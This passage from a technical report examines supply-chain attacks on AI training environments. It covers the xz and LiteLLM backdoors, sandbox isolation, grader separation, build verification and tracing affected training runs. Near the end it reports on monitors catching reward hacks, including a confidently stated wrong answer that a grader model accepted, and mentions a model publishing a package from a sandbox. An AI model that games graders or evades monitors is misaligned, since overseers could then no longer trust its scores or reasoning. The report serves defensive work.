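Other flaws remain dangerous offline. If the grader runs in the same container as the model, a bug that lets an ordinary user become root could let the model change protected test files. A bug in a library that opens the model's output is dangerous even if the grader has its own container, because the model controls what that library reads. For example, a grader for drawing tasks might use an old image-processing package. Flaws like these need fixing sooner than flaws in a web framework that nothing in the task uses.

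Operators can apply urgent fixes to the software that isolates the sandbox without affecting the graders. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so operators can patch the kernel without rebuilding any images.

### Install online, then run offline

Installing packages usually requires a network connection, but running them often doesn't. In a two-phase design, the environment is online during setup and goes offline before the model starts work.

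According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts in the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, have full internet access, but Codex then runs without it unless the user has enabled it. By contrast, E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, gives them open internet access by default and leaves users to restrict it.

For reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect documents a similar sequence in its training library, verifiers, which can run Harbor tasks:

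1. The library prepares the task and installs the agent's software with network access.
2. Immediately before the agent starts, it applies the task's network rules, which may block all access.
3. The rules stay in force until scoring is finished, unless the task uses a separate grading sandbox with rules of its own.

Harbor's sample grader downloads packages at scoring time. If the rules in the third step blocked all access, those downloads would fail, and the builders would have to put the packages in an image beforehand.

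Going offline stops malware from sending out stolen data or downloading more code. The backdoor in LiteLLM 1.107.0 contacted its server every hour, which it could not have done offline. The block has to include DNS lookups, because malware can send data out through them, as torchtriton did. It is easy to leave DNS open by mistake. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, the "no-network" setting on TensorLake, one of the sandbox services Harbor supports, blocks DNS, but the setting that permits only approved hosts leaves it available.

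Malicious packages can still act during setup. If setup started Python after installing LiteLLM 1.82.8, the malware could have stolen everything it found before the connection closed. If setup needs a password for a private registry, that password should give read-only access, expire quickly and be deleted before the model starts.

An offline sandbox also doesn't prevent wrong scores. A package that makes a comparison function accept bad answers doesn't need a network connection, because the false reward leaves the sandbox by the same route as a correct one. NVIDIA's malicious library didn't need a connection either.

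### When the model chooses the packages

Some tasks are meant to teach a model to find and install software, so they need a source of packages during the rollout. No lockfile covers those packages, because nobody knows in advance which ones the model will choose.

One option is to let the sandbox contact only certain hosts. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, blocks internet access from its sandboxes by default. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* gives an example that permits `pypi.org`, which lists Python packages, and `files.pythonhosted.org`, which stores them. Harbor's own example permits `pypi.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`. Since Harbor matches plain host names exactly, pip could look up packages but not download their files.

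A list of allowed hosts is a crude filter, because allowing PyPI also allows every package on it, including malware uploaded ten minutes earlier. OpenAI's preset list for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including GitHub, where the attacker behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 stored the address of the backdoor's server.

Data can also leave through an approved host. METR warns that an agent could upload it to a package index. For some sandboxes, METR runs a proxy that accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information, with an exception that allows `git clone` but not `git push`. OpenAI offers a similar restriction. Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, and a restriction like this would have blocked the ordinary way of doing so. An agent could still leak data by putting it in the web address it requests.

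An allowlisted mirror gives much finer control, because it limits the sandbox to approved packages and can also enforce a cooldown and block versions with known flaws. Language models tend to write a version number along with the code, and *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines working programs that request a vulnerable release. It also cites an analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations written with the help of language models, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions were invented. An invented version usually just makes the installation fail. It is less dangerous than an invented package name, because only someone with publishing rights to the package can supply it.

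The mirror makes the task less realistic, though. A programmer choosing a library has to tell good packages from abandoned or malicious ones, and a model that sees only approved packages never practices this. If the mirror contains little beyond what the known solution needs, the model can also get clues to the answer from its contents. A good solution that uses a package missing from the mirror will fail, and training will then discourage a reasonable choice.

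A less restrictive choice is to offer everything PyPI had published by a date a few weeks ago. If the sandbox reaches PyPI through a filter that hides newer files, it won't receive malware that PyPI has since deleted. A stored copy from the same date would still contain that malware until its operator removed it. Neither would stop an attack nobody has noticed yet, but the filter seems a reasonable compromise for tasks meant to teach package selection.

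### Keeping the grader's packages apart

Whatever the model installs should not end up in the grader's Python installation. Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading sandboxes on 15 May. The task lists the files to copy from the model's sandbox, and the grader examines them in a second sandbox with its own packages and network rules. Harbor recommends installing the grader's packages in its image beforehand, partly because downloads at scoring time are unreliable.

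In Prime Intellect's version, the library shuts down the model's sandbox before it starts a fresh one for grading. It replaces the tests with the original copies and deletes any old reward files, so a package in the first sandbox can't leave a false score behind. Users can turn the separation off with the `ignore_separate_verifier` setting to avoid running a second sandbox for every task.

Separating the grader from the model's environment works best when the result is simple data, such as a number or a table. Coding tasks are harder, because the grader has to run the model's program, which may need packages the model installed. If the task copies the model's whole Python environment to the grader, any malicious `.pth` file comes with it. If it copies only the source code and installs dependencies from the grader's own lockfile, a correct program will fail when it needs a package that isn't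 in the lockfile.

Such tasks would be safer with the model's program running in one container and a grader in a second container that sends it inputs and checks the outputs. A malicious package could still make the program give wrong answers, but it couldn't replace the function that checks them. Tests that import the program directly would have to be rewritten, which would be a lot of work for a collection of tens of thousands of tasks.

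### Replacing small packages with generated code

Some packages don't need to be installed. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that any installation could bring in a poisoned package from deep in the dependency tree. According to *litellm Supply Chain Attack*, he increasingly prefers to have a language model write simple functions instead. An essay about his argument, *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, adds that depending on a package exposes users to all its future versions and maintainers.

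zwischenzugs' *Reinventing The Wheel, Now At A Bargain Price!* adds the economic argument that libraries create continuing work, such as upgrades and audits, while writing code has become cheap. It describes a developer in the defense industry who had a language model reproduce the small part they needed from a large library. It recommends this for simple functions that tests can cover thoroughly, but advises against it for cryptography or time zones.

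*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) tested single-file replacements for popular Python packages, written with a language model's help and using only Python's standard library. The researchers compared the replacements' results with those of the originals and found that performance was limited by computation that the originals did in compiled C code. A numerical library such as numpy is therefore a poor candidate for replacement, but many small utilities are written entirely in Python.

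Removing all five packages from Harbor's sample grader wouldn't require generated code. With minor changes, its three tests could run on unittest, the test runner that comes with Python.

Open Source Security (2025) warns that developers who replace their dependencies with AI-written code become responsible for all its flaws and upkeep. In *The LISP curse, now coming to your ecosystem!*, Zöller (2026) expects that if people generate their own code, maintainers will get less feedback and fewer people will publish new libraries, which will give others even more reason to generate code. A library with fewer users would also have less chance of someone like Freund noticing a backdoor.

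A much larger rewrite introduced security flaws. In early 2026, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild the programming interface of the web framework Next.js in under a week, for about $1,100. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, reports a serious flaw in the result, called vinext, that let people bypass its login checks. According to *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, some of its vulnerabilities were copies of ones Next.js had already fixed. Hacktron's *vinext* explains that the tests guiding the AI mostly checked whether features worked, while security flaws tend to lie in cases nobody wrote a test for. PentesterLab (2026) argues that mature software contains years of fixes that a quick rebuild misses.

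This is weak evidence against Karpathy's proposal, because he was talking about simple functions and Next.js is a large framework. But missing tests can also be a problem for small grader components. Answer checkers have to handle many ways of writing the same result, and the four that Xin compared disagreed widely even though no attacker had tampered with them. A generated replacement could easily reject a correct format that its tests left out, and training would then penalize correct answers. Before using a replacement, a developer should run it and the original package on a large set of real model answers, in a sandbox with no network connection, and examine every disagreement.

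## Would review, reproducible builds or signatures have stopped these attacks?

Lockfiles and private copies control which files a training environment receives, but they don't show whether those files are safe. To find out, people can read the source code, rebuild the package and compare the result, or check who published it. These methods cover different steps between the maintainer's source code and the file that pip or apt installs, and an attacker looks for a step that nobody checks.

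### What could a reviewer have seen?

A code reviewer reads changes to a project's source before they take effect. To get past the reviewer, an attacker has to make the malicious code look harmless or keep it out of the changes the reviewer reads. Jia Tan did both, hiding the xz payload in binary test files, for which review tools can't show readable changes, and putting the code that activated it only in the release tarball. Lins and colleagues add that Jia Tan put the name of the activating file in `.gitignore`, a list of files that git should leave out of the repository.

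The LiteLLM attackers got around review by uploading straight to PyPI in March and by switching off the approval rule in October.

Lins and colleagues divided the xz attack into five stages, from building trust to using the backdoor, and considered measures that might have interrupted it. They call their analysis preliminary. The table shows how their proposals apply to what Jia Tan did.

| Proposed measure | Likely effect on the xz attack | Main weakness |
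|---|---|---|
| A second person approves every change | Jia Tan would have needed Collin's approval for the test files | The tarball doesn't go through this approval |
| New maintainers prove their identity | Jia Tan would have needed a real, stolen or borrowed identity | Attackers can bribe or blackmail people with genuine documents |
| Stronger logins and signed commits | None, because Jia Tan used their own account | They protect only against stolen accounts |
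| Companies fund and support maintainers | Collin might have had less reason to share control | Somebody has to pay |
| A public log records every release | None, because Jia Tan was allowed to publish releases | It exposes only releases that the real maintainers didn't make |
| Distributions build from git | The activating file would have been missing | Many projects still distribute separate tarballs |
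| Libraries run in separate processes | The payload could not have replaced a function inside sshd | Each program needs a lot of extra work |
| Courts punish attackers | Possible deterrence | Investigators have to identify the attacker first |

The identity check would have made the attack riskier but not impossible. Debian's maintainers already meet newcomers in person and check their identity documents before accepting their signing keys. An operation willing to spend more than two years on xz might have found someone to attend such a meeting, but investigators would then have had a name or a face to start from.

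Storing the commands that generate binary test files instead of the files themselves, as Lins and colleagues suggest, looks more promising. Jia Tan claimed to have generated the second pair of malicious files from a fixed seed. If xz had required the generating script, Jia Tan would have had to put the payload in readable code or submit a script that didn't produce the files.

### Looking for backdoors by running the code

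Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, test what a change does when it runs. Their tool, Lily, relies on fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. For each input, Lily records which types of system call the program makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Lily checks a new version in three steps:

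1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests and treats every combination of system calls that occurs as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, looking for an input that produces any other combination.
3. It gives the same input to the old version. If the old version doesn't produce that combination, Lily reports a possible backdoor and points to the changed lines involved.

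The researchers tested Lily on 13 backdoors. Three came from real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and researchers had constructed the other ten. The xz backdoor was not among them. They planted each backdoor in a single commit and in full releases, and ran every test 20 times.

| Measurement | Single commits | Full releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
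| False alarms on harmless changes | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| False alarms without the old-version check | 14% | 20% |
| False alarms without the check for normal behavior | 10% | 58% |

In the vsFTPd attack, a username containing ":)" opened remote access to the server. The malicious release changed 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these to the seven relevant lines.

Lily would probably have missed xz. It can test only what a project's own fuzzing setup allows, and Jia Tan had already got OSS-Fuzz to disable IFUNC, which the payload needed. The payload looked for sshd and waited for a message signed with the attacker's private key, which a fuzzer has practically no chance of producing. Kokkonis and colleagues name cryptographic checks like this one as a way to evade Lily. They argue that code a fuzzer can't reach may attract attention, but in their sample the fuzzer reached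 only about 32% of the lines it could have tested, so unreached code is common.

Lily would have trouble with LiteLLM's malware for the opposite reason. The malware needed no secret input and, in two of the three malicious versions, ran whenever Python started. Because Lily learns what is normal by running the new version, it would treat malware that runs every time as normal. A simpler test would suit such malware better. It would start Python before and after an update and compare the network connections and files that Python opens.

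Neither test would reliably catch a package that only changes a grader's verdict. Kokkonis and colleagues assume that any meaningful backdoor has to make system calls, because a program needs them for all contact with the outside world. But a comparison function can accept a wrong answer by returning "true", which takes no system call, and the grader then writes the reward as usual.

An attacker could also get a later backdoor past Lily by first adding the backdoor's trigger inputs to the collection of normal examples. With 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

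### Can a score predict the next xz?

Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, score whole projects instead of individual changes. They combine four ratings, with higher numbers meaning more risk:

risk = 0.3 × dependency impact + 0.2 × payload concealment + 0.3 × community quality + 0.2 × continuous integration

Dependency impact measures how many important packages rely on the project, and payload concealment measures how many binary files could hide a payload. Community quality covers how carefully people review changes and how easily newcomers gain control, and continuous integration covers the safety of automated workflows. Most inputs are counts or settings, but the language model GPT-4o assesses others, such as whether a pull request's description matches its changes.

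The researchers rated 66 important Debian packages and used xz as a case study, more than a year after its backdoor became public. It got the maximum of 1.0 for binaries in test files and for the importance of the packages that depend on it. It scored 0.58 for weak review, 0.64 for easy access to privileges and 0.21 on popularity. With the framework's weights, its overall rating for community quality comes to

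0.2 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.53

The framework's score for the weakness Jia Tan exploited was only moderate. The framework matches xz well elsewhere, but this is weak evidence because the researchers designed parts of it with xz in mind. Some of xz's warning signs are also common. Of the 66 packages, 35% were high-risk for binaries in test files and 53% for easy access to privileges.

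Yan and colleagues also link xz's weak GitHub workflow settings to the payload activating undetected. This is unconvincing because the payload entered the library on the distributions' build machines, which those settings didn't control. The project rankings hardly changed when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with other models, but that doesn't necessarily make them accurate. A team could reasonably use the ratings to decide which packages to examine first, but a low rating isn't a reason to trust a package.

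### Comparing independent builds

A reproducible build gives byte-for-byte the same output whenever the same source is compiled. Two people can therefore build a package on separate machines and compare the hashes. To evade this check, an attacker has to tamper with both builds or with something they share.

Reproducible builds work well against an attack on a single build machine. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malware waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file. A second build on a clean machine would not have contained the change.

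With xz, the result would have depended on the source and the type of build:

| Second build of xz 5.6.1 | Comparison with Debian's library |
|---|---|
| From the release tarball, as a Debian package | They match, because both contain the backdoor |
| From the release tarball, compiled by hand | They differ, but different build settings could be the reason |
| From git, as a Debian package | They differ, because git lacks the activating file |

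If everyone had built from the release tarball, reproducible builds would have confirmed that the backdoored package matched its source. Building from git would have left the backdoor out, and comparing that library with the one built from the tarball could have exposed it. Comparing the tarball directly with the git source would have been less useful, because legitimate tarballs also contain files that aren't in git.

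Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from git. The researchers couldn't trace the source of 9 others, and the rest used separately uploaded tarballs or another distribution channel. The researchers suggest that hosting sites label manual uploads as less trustworthy, and that projects create their tarballs in an automated workflow whose instructions anyone can read.

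Building xz from git is awkward because the repository doesn't contain the `configure` script. A distribution has to generate it with additional tools, and it may need xz to unpack those. NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds packages from exact recipes, needs an existing copy of xz to build one from source. But it could build xz from the tarball first, prepare the other tools, build xz again from git, and compare the results. Malka has written a separate paper on using reproducible builds to validate such steps, with xz as the example. An earlier study that Malka co-wrote found that package management like NixOS's makes builds reproducible at scale.

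Both malicious LiteLLM releases would have failed a comparison with the public source, which never contained the malicious files. For version 1.107.0, Singh compared every file in the source distribution with the files on GitHub. The release didn't match its tag, which pointed to a commit whose version number was 1.108.0. It matched a later commit, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases. The fifth added the malicious build setting. An automatic check that rejected every difference would have blocked genuine releases too, so somebody would have had to decide which differences mattered.

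### When both builds use the same bad tool

Two matching builds can both be malicious if they use the same compromised tool. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a backdoor into certain programs. It also inserted its malicious code into new copies of itself, so the attack survived even though the compiler's source was clean.

Malka and colleagues did this on NixOS with a humbler tool called strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs. NixOS starts its builds from a small set of ready-made programs called the bootstrap seed. The researchers replaced only the copy of strip in this seed:

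1. NixOS compiled a new strip from clean source.
2. The bad strip processed the new one, as it does with nearly every finished program, and added the malicious code to it.
3. The new strip did the same to the next copy and to the other programs that NixOS built.

The researchers then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 contained the malicious code. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe doesn't run `strip`. Every package built successfully, and the installer passed NixOS's functional tests.

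Anyone who repeated the build from the same seed would have got identical files and found nothing wrong. Diverse double-compiling, which compares results from two different compilers, wouldn't have helped either, because both builds would have used the compromised strip. Bootstrappable builds reduce how much software people have to trust at the start. The GNU Guix distribution has cut its binary seed to a few hundred bytes and builds its whole toolchain from readable source.

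This was a laboratory demonstration, and the xz and LiteLLM attackers didn't need anything so elaborate. But it affects how a team should compare its own images, because two builds of an image from the same base image share whatever is wrong with that base.

### What a signature would have proved

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key approved the exact bytes of a file. To pass a signature check, an attacker needs the key or control of a system that uses it. Jia Tan had a maintainer's key, so both backdoored releases of xz would have passed.

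PyPI's trusted publishing protects against stolen passwords and upload tokens. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs on GitHub, it receives signed proof of its identity, which PyPI exchanges for a short-lived upload token.

LiteLLM did not yet use trusted publishing in March, when the malicious Trivy scanner stole its pipeline's credentials. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* concludes that it would have prevented the unauthorized upload.

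That is probably right for the attack as it happened, provided LiteLLM had deleted its old PyPI token. But the malicious scanner was already running inside the pipeline, so if LiteLLM had scanned and published in the same job, the malware could have requested a short-lived token or altered the package before upload. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes a plan to separate tests, security scans and publishing, which addresses this weakness.

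*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by the company Mozilla.ai, claims that trusted publishing stops attackers from using a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. The October attack on LiteLLM is a counterexample, because stolen GitHub accounts were enough to redirect, start and approve the release.

PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the attack, lists the defenses LiteLLM had added since March, including trusted publishing, a separate release repository and container images signed with Cosign. These defenses didn't help because the attacker controlled the pipeline that did the signing.

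It is unclear whether the PyPI files also carried a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced a package. Even a genuine one might not have helped. PyPI's attestations can identify the repository whose workflow published a package, which here would have been LiteLLM's real release repository, but the workflow had downloaded the code from somewhere else. The attestation would have exposed this only if it had also recorded that source and someone had noticed that it belonged to `Berri-AI` instead of `BerriAI`.

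In November, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity for each signature, so there is no permanent key to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign malware. A public release log with automatic alerts could help by alerting LiteLLM's staff to a release that none of them had started. In October, they took about 80 minutes to discover such a release.

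### What can a team check for itself?

Some of these checks work without any help from a package's maintainers, while others depend on how the project or the Linux distribution operates.

| Check | What the team can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Read updates to the few packages in a grader | Careful approval of changes and new maintainers |
| Behavior test | Run each update in an isolated sandbox and compare it with the previous version | Good fuzzing setups, if it uses a tool like Lily |
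| Source comparison | Compare the package with the project's public source | Accurate version tags and a public repository |
| Independent build | Rebuild important packages and its own images | Packages that build reproducibly, and distributions that build from git |
| Signature or attestation | Reject missing signatures and unexpected publishers | Projects that sign releases and protect their accounts |

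Source comparison is a good first check because it would have exposed both LiteLLM attacks and takes little work for packages written in plain Python. Mozilla.ai recommends unpacking the wheel and comparing it with the tagged source. Reviewers should do this without installing the package, so that none of its code runs. Generated metadata will differ, but reviewers should investigate any unexplained `.pth` or `sitecustomize.py` file first.

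For Harbor's sample grader, the team would have to compare only five packages each time it refreshes the lockfile. It could also read the changes between versions, since a comparison can't detect malicious code that is already in the public source. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a Rust tool that checks whether people the user trusts have audited each dependency. If AI developers shared audits in a similar way, they wouldn't each have to read the same pytest update.

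Human review of every package in tens of thousands of sandbox images is impractical. A team could automate the source comparison for those images and reserve human review for graders, shared base images and the machines that hold credentials. For system packages such as xz, the team would have to rebuild Debian's or Ubuntu's package from git and explain every difference. Few environment builders are likely to do that for a whole image, so in practice they depend on the distributions to do it.

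## How can one tell which training runs used a bad package?

Some malicious packages will get past all these checks, and an AI developer will probably first hear of one from a public advisory. By then the package may be in dozens of images, and a model may have trained on the rollouts that used them. The developer then has to identify the affected runs from whatever records it already has.

### Turning an advisory into a search

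LiteLLM's March 2026 notice is a typical advisory. It gives the two malicious versions, a time window, a file to look for (`litellm_init.pth`) and two domains to search for in network logs. It also lists hashes of clean releases, so a team can check its stored copies of older versions.

The notice includes user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two versions. A team that ran them unchanged could wrongly conclude that it was safe. By default, the scripts cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, but LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00. They search for `litellm-1.82.7`, which is pip's format, and miss `litellm==1.82.7`, which is uv's. They also count a job as having no match if its log no longer exists.

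LiteLLM also suggests running `pip show litellm`, which would start the malware in version 1.82.8. Its sample command for finding the `.pth` file is safer, but it searches only the Python 3.13 folder, so it would find nothing in an image with Python 3.12. Investigators can avoid both problems by searching all the files in a stored image without starting a container from it.

Version numbers can mislead too. Debian fixed xz by returning to version 5.4.5, but Bonaccorso's advisory lists the clean package as `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`, so a search for "5.6.1" would wrongly flag it. The advisory also lists a version uploaded on 1 February 2024 as compromised, presumably as a precaution, since Jia Tan added the malicious test files to git three weeks later. Matching files by hash avoids confusion over version numbers, if somebody has published the malicious file's hash.

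### Which records connect a package to a run?

| Record | Question it answers | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved lockfile, including hashes and build tools | Which exact files did the installer use? | A range such as "3.0 or later" could mean any of several versions |
| Image digest, stored with every rollout | Which rollouts used an infected image? | A tag may have pointed to different images during the run |
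| Registry | Did the file come from PyPI or a private copy? | A mirror may have supplied the file after PyPI removed it |
| Install time | Was the malicious version available then? | Every installation of an unpinned package is suspect |
| Location | Was the package in the grader, the sandbox or both? | Nobody knows whether it could have changed scores directly |

The lockfile has to include build tools because a tool can alter an image while building it and then be absent from the finished image.

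With these records, the search has four steps:

1. Find every lockfile and stored image that contains the malicious file.
2. Look up the digests of those images in the rollout logs.
3. Group the matching rollouts by training run.
4. Mark whether the package was in the grader or only in the sandbox.

### An example with 400 environments

Suppose Northlab, the invented company from earlier, has 400 environments, each supplying 500 rollouts to a training run. An advisory reports that version 3.2.0 of `tablecmp`, an invented package for comparing tables, was malicious. PyPI offered that version for six hours on 12 May. The malware was in the wheel but not the source distribution.

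| Records that Northlab checks | Environments still suspect |
|---|---|
| Build files with version ranges | 250 |
| Resolved lockfiles | 14 |
| File hashes | 9 |
| Image digests in the rollout logs | 8 |

Northlab can use the build files to rule out 150 environments, which either don't depend on `tablecmp` or pin an older version. The other 250 accept version 3.0 or later. Without further records, Northlab would have to treat 125,000 of a run's 200,000 rollouts as suspect.

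The lockfiles show that only 14 environments received version 3.2.0, and five of those used the clean source distribution. Northlab had replaced one of the nine infected images before any rollout used it. That leaves eight environments, two with the package in the grader and six with it only in the sandbox.

Searching by install time alone would have been less accurate, flagging five clean images and missing three infected ones. Northlab built 11 of the 14 images during the six hours, including the five clean ones. The other three got the malicious wheel from Northlab's own mirror a day later.

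The rollout logs then show which runs were exposed:

| Training run | Infected environments used | Exposed rollouts | Package in a grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4,000 (2%) | Yes, for 1,000 rollouts |
| B | 3 | 1,500 (0.75%) | No |
| C, finished before 12 May | 0 | 0 | No |

A grader that installs packages at scoring time, like Harbor's sample, needs a separate record for each rollout. If one of Northlab's graders had downloaded `tablecmp` anew for each of 500 rollouts spread evenly over ten days, about 12 would have fallen within the six hours. Without those records, all 500 would be suspect.

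### What Linux distributions rebuilt after xz

Linux distributions faced a similar problem in March 2024 and had to act before anyone fully understood the payload. On a Debian mailing list, one developer pointed out that how much they had to clean up depended on whether the backdoor attacked only sshd. Many other programs load liblzma, and many Debian developers ran the affected editions on their own machines.

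*What's happening in Noble repositories?*, an Ubuntu forum thread about the release then in preparation, distinguished two kinds of exposure. Most programs that use liblzma load it when they run, so replacing the library was enough to fix them. But the bad version had also been in the build environment of every x86-64 package built since 26 February, and nobody yet knew whether it had altered any of them.

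Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to remove every package built after 26 February for the Noble Numbat release and rebuild it in a new build environment. This delayed the beta by a week (Zemczak, 2024, *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)*).

openSUSE made a similar choice. Its Tumbleweed edition included the backdoored xz from 7 to 28 March, as Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, reports. Its packager for xz, Mueller (2024), in *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor*, explains how far the damage might have spread:

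1. openSUSE used xz to unpack the source code of the compiler GCC.
2. It checked the signature on the packed source, but not whether the unpacked files still matched it.
3. A malicious xz could therefore have altered the compiler.
4. The altered compiler could have changed every package built with it.

openSUSE had no evidence that this had happened. Understanding the payload would have taken a couple more hours, so the team threw away everything built with the suspect xz or GCC and rebuilt it from a safe backup. The rebuild took little human work, because openSUSE regularly practices rebuilding the distribution this way and has automated it.

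Debian was more cautious and stopped processing packages for its archive. On 31 March, Joerg Jaspert announced that it would resume "based on updated knowledge". He left decisions about the build machines to the teams in charge of them. According to Norwood, Debian also postponed an update to its stable edition while it investigated.

*Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* (Cascadian, 2024) describes a volunteer's test of whether Debian's build machines had produced altered packages. Cascadian rebuilt 11 security updates for the stable edition, plus the repaired xz, and got files identical to Debian's every time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Cascadian skipped large packages such as Firefox and Chromium and warned that the test machine might itself have run the bad xz at some point.

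Debian also had to find its infected cloud images, a problem similar to finding infected sandboxes. In *pull images with compromised xz packages*, Vandegrift (2024) dated the exposure using manifests, which list the packages in each daily image. Images of the testing edition were exposed from 5 to 28 March, and those of unstable from 27 February onward. Vandegrift had checked only the images for one processor type on Microsoft's cloud service, so the dates for other images were inferred. At least a year later, Debian's task list for the incident still had open entries for removing cloud images.

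An AI developer can rebuild suspect images, as openSUSE and Canonical did with their packages, but rebuilding doesn't reveal what the old images did during earlier rollouts.

### Installed, executed, or changed a score?

| Finding | Good evidence | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The package was installed | The malicious file's hash in a lockfile or stored image | Assuming that a permitted version was the installed one |
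| Its malicious code ran | A connection to the attacker's server, or another trace that only running code leaves | Assuming that code ran because its file is present |
| A score changed | A stored output that a clean grader scores differently because of the package | Assuming that every difference is tampering |

Installation is stronger evidence of execution for some packages than for others. Any Python grader with LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed almost certainly ran the malware, but a grader with 1.82.7 ran it only if it imported the gateway file. The xz payload attacked only sshd, and Freund found that it also needed a language setting to be present, so a sandbox could contain the infected library for thousands of rollouts without activating the attack.

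A lack of traces is weak evidence that the code didn't run. Operators usually delete a container after its rollout, and malware in an offline sandbox can't contact its server. Meissner warned openSUSE users that they probably couldn't detect a break-in by examining the machine. Investigators can start a stored image in isolation and watch what it does, but a payload that runs only under particular conditions may do nothing during the test.

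### Re-scoring stored outputs

To find out whether scores changed, a team can regrade the model's outputs from training with a clean grader and compare the results with the original rewards. This works even if the team can't trigger the malicious code again, because the stored rewards already include any change it made.

A team can rescore a run with a clean grader only if it kept the outputs, such as the final project files for a coding task, and not only the rewards. The clean grader should differ from the original only in the suspect package, because changing other packages can change the score too. Some tests give different results from one run to the next. Scoring the same outputs twice with the clean grader shows how often this happens, and somebody then has to examine the remaining differences between the original and clean scores.

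Re-scoring is less useful for the six Northlab environments that had `tablecmp` only in the sandbox. If the package showed the model false information, the grader may still have scored the resulting work correctly. Investigators would have to read those rollouts, or repeat some of them in a clean sandbox and compare what the model saw.

### How many scores are enough?

Northlab can re-score all 1,000 rollouts from its two suspect graders. A malicious package in a shared base image might expose 100,000, and the team may want to start with a random sample. If a share *p* of the scores is wrong, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one wrong score is

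1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Share of scores that are wrong | Wrong scores among 100,000 | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 30,000 |

If a sample of 299 scores contains no wrong ones, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all scores are wrong, but not that all are correct. If 0.1% were wrong, a sample of that size would have only a 26% chance of including a wrong score.

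Random sampling works poorly when the changes depend on a rare trigger. Suppose the malicious grader passes failing work only if the program uses a particular plotting library. Fifty of the 100,000 rollouts use it, and 20 of those get a false pass. A random sample of 2,995 would have only about a 45% chance of including any of the 20. Re-scoring the 50 rollouts that use the library would find them all, but the investigators would have to suspect the library first. Reverse-engineering the malware might reveal the trigger. If it doesn't, they can group the rollouts, for example by environment, programming language or imported library, and sample from each group.

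Monitors that read training rollouts can also suggest where to look, though they miss some wrong scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes testing part of the company's monitoring system on realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. The system detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. One that it didn't reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

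For coding tasks, re-scoring every output may be simpler than designing a sample. If each test run takes a minute, 100,000 test runs take about 1,670 machine-hours, or a little over three hours on 500 machines. Tasks that use a language model as the judge cost more to re-score, and the judge's scores may vary between runs.

### Anthropic's 8 percent

The same Anthropic report describes a fault that the company measured in its own training environments after the fact. A technical error, involving no package or attacker, gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, or rollouts. Anthropic generally avoids this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

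Anthropic traced the error to three groups of environments, covering graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and technical tasks. It also found that the error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To trace either an error like this or a malicious package, a developer has to know which environments contained the bad code and which runs used them.

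The 8% figure measures exposure, not the share of rewards that were wrong. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. Re-scoring the exposed rollouts with the reasoning hidden could show how many rewards depended on that reasoning, but it would not show how the model would have turned out without the error.

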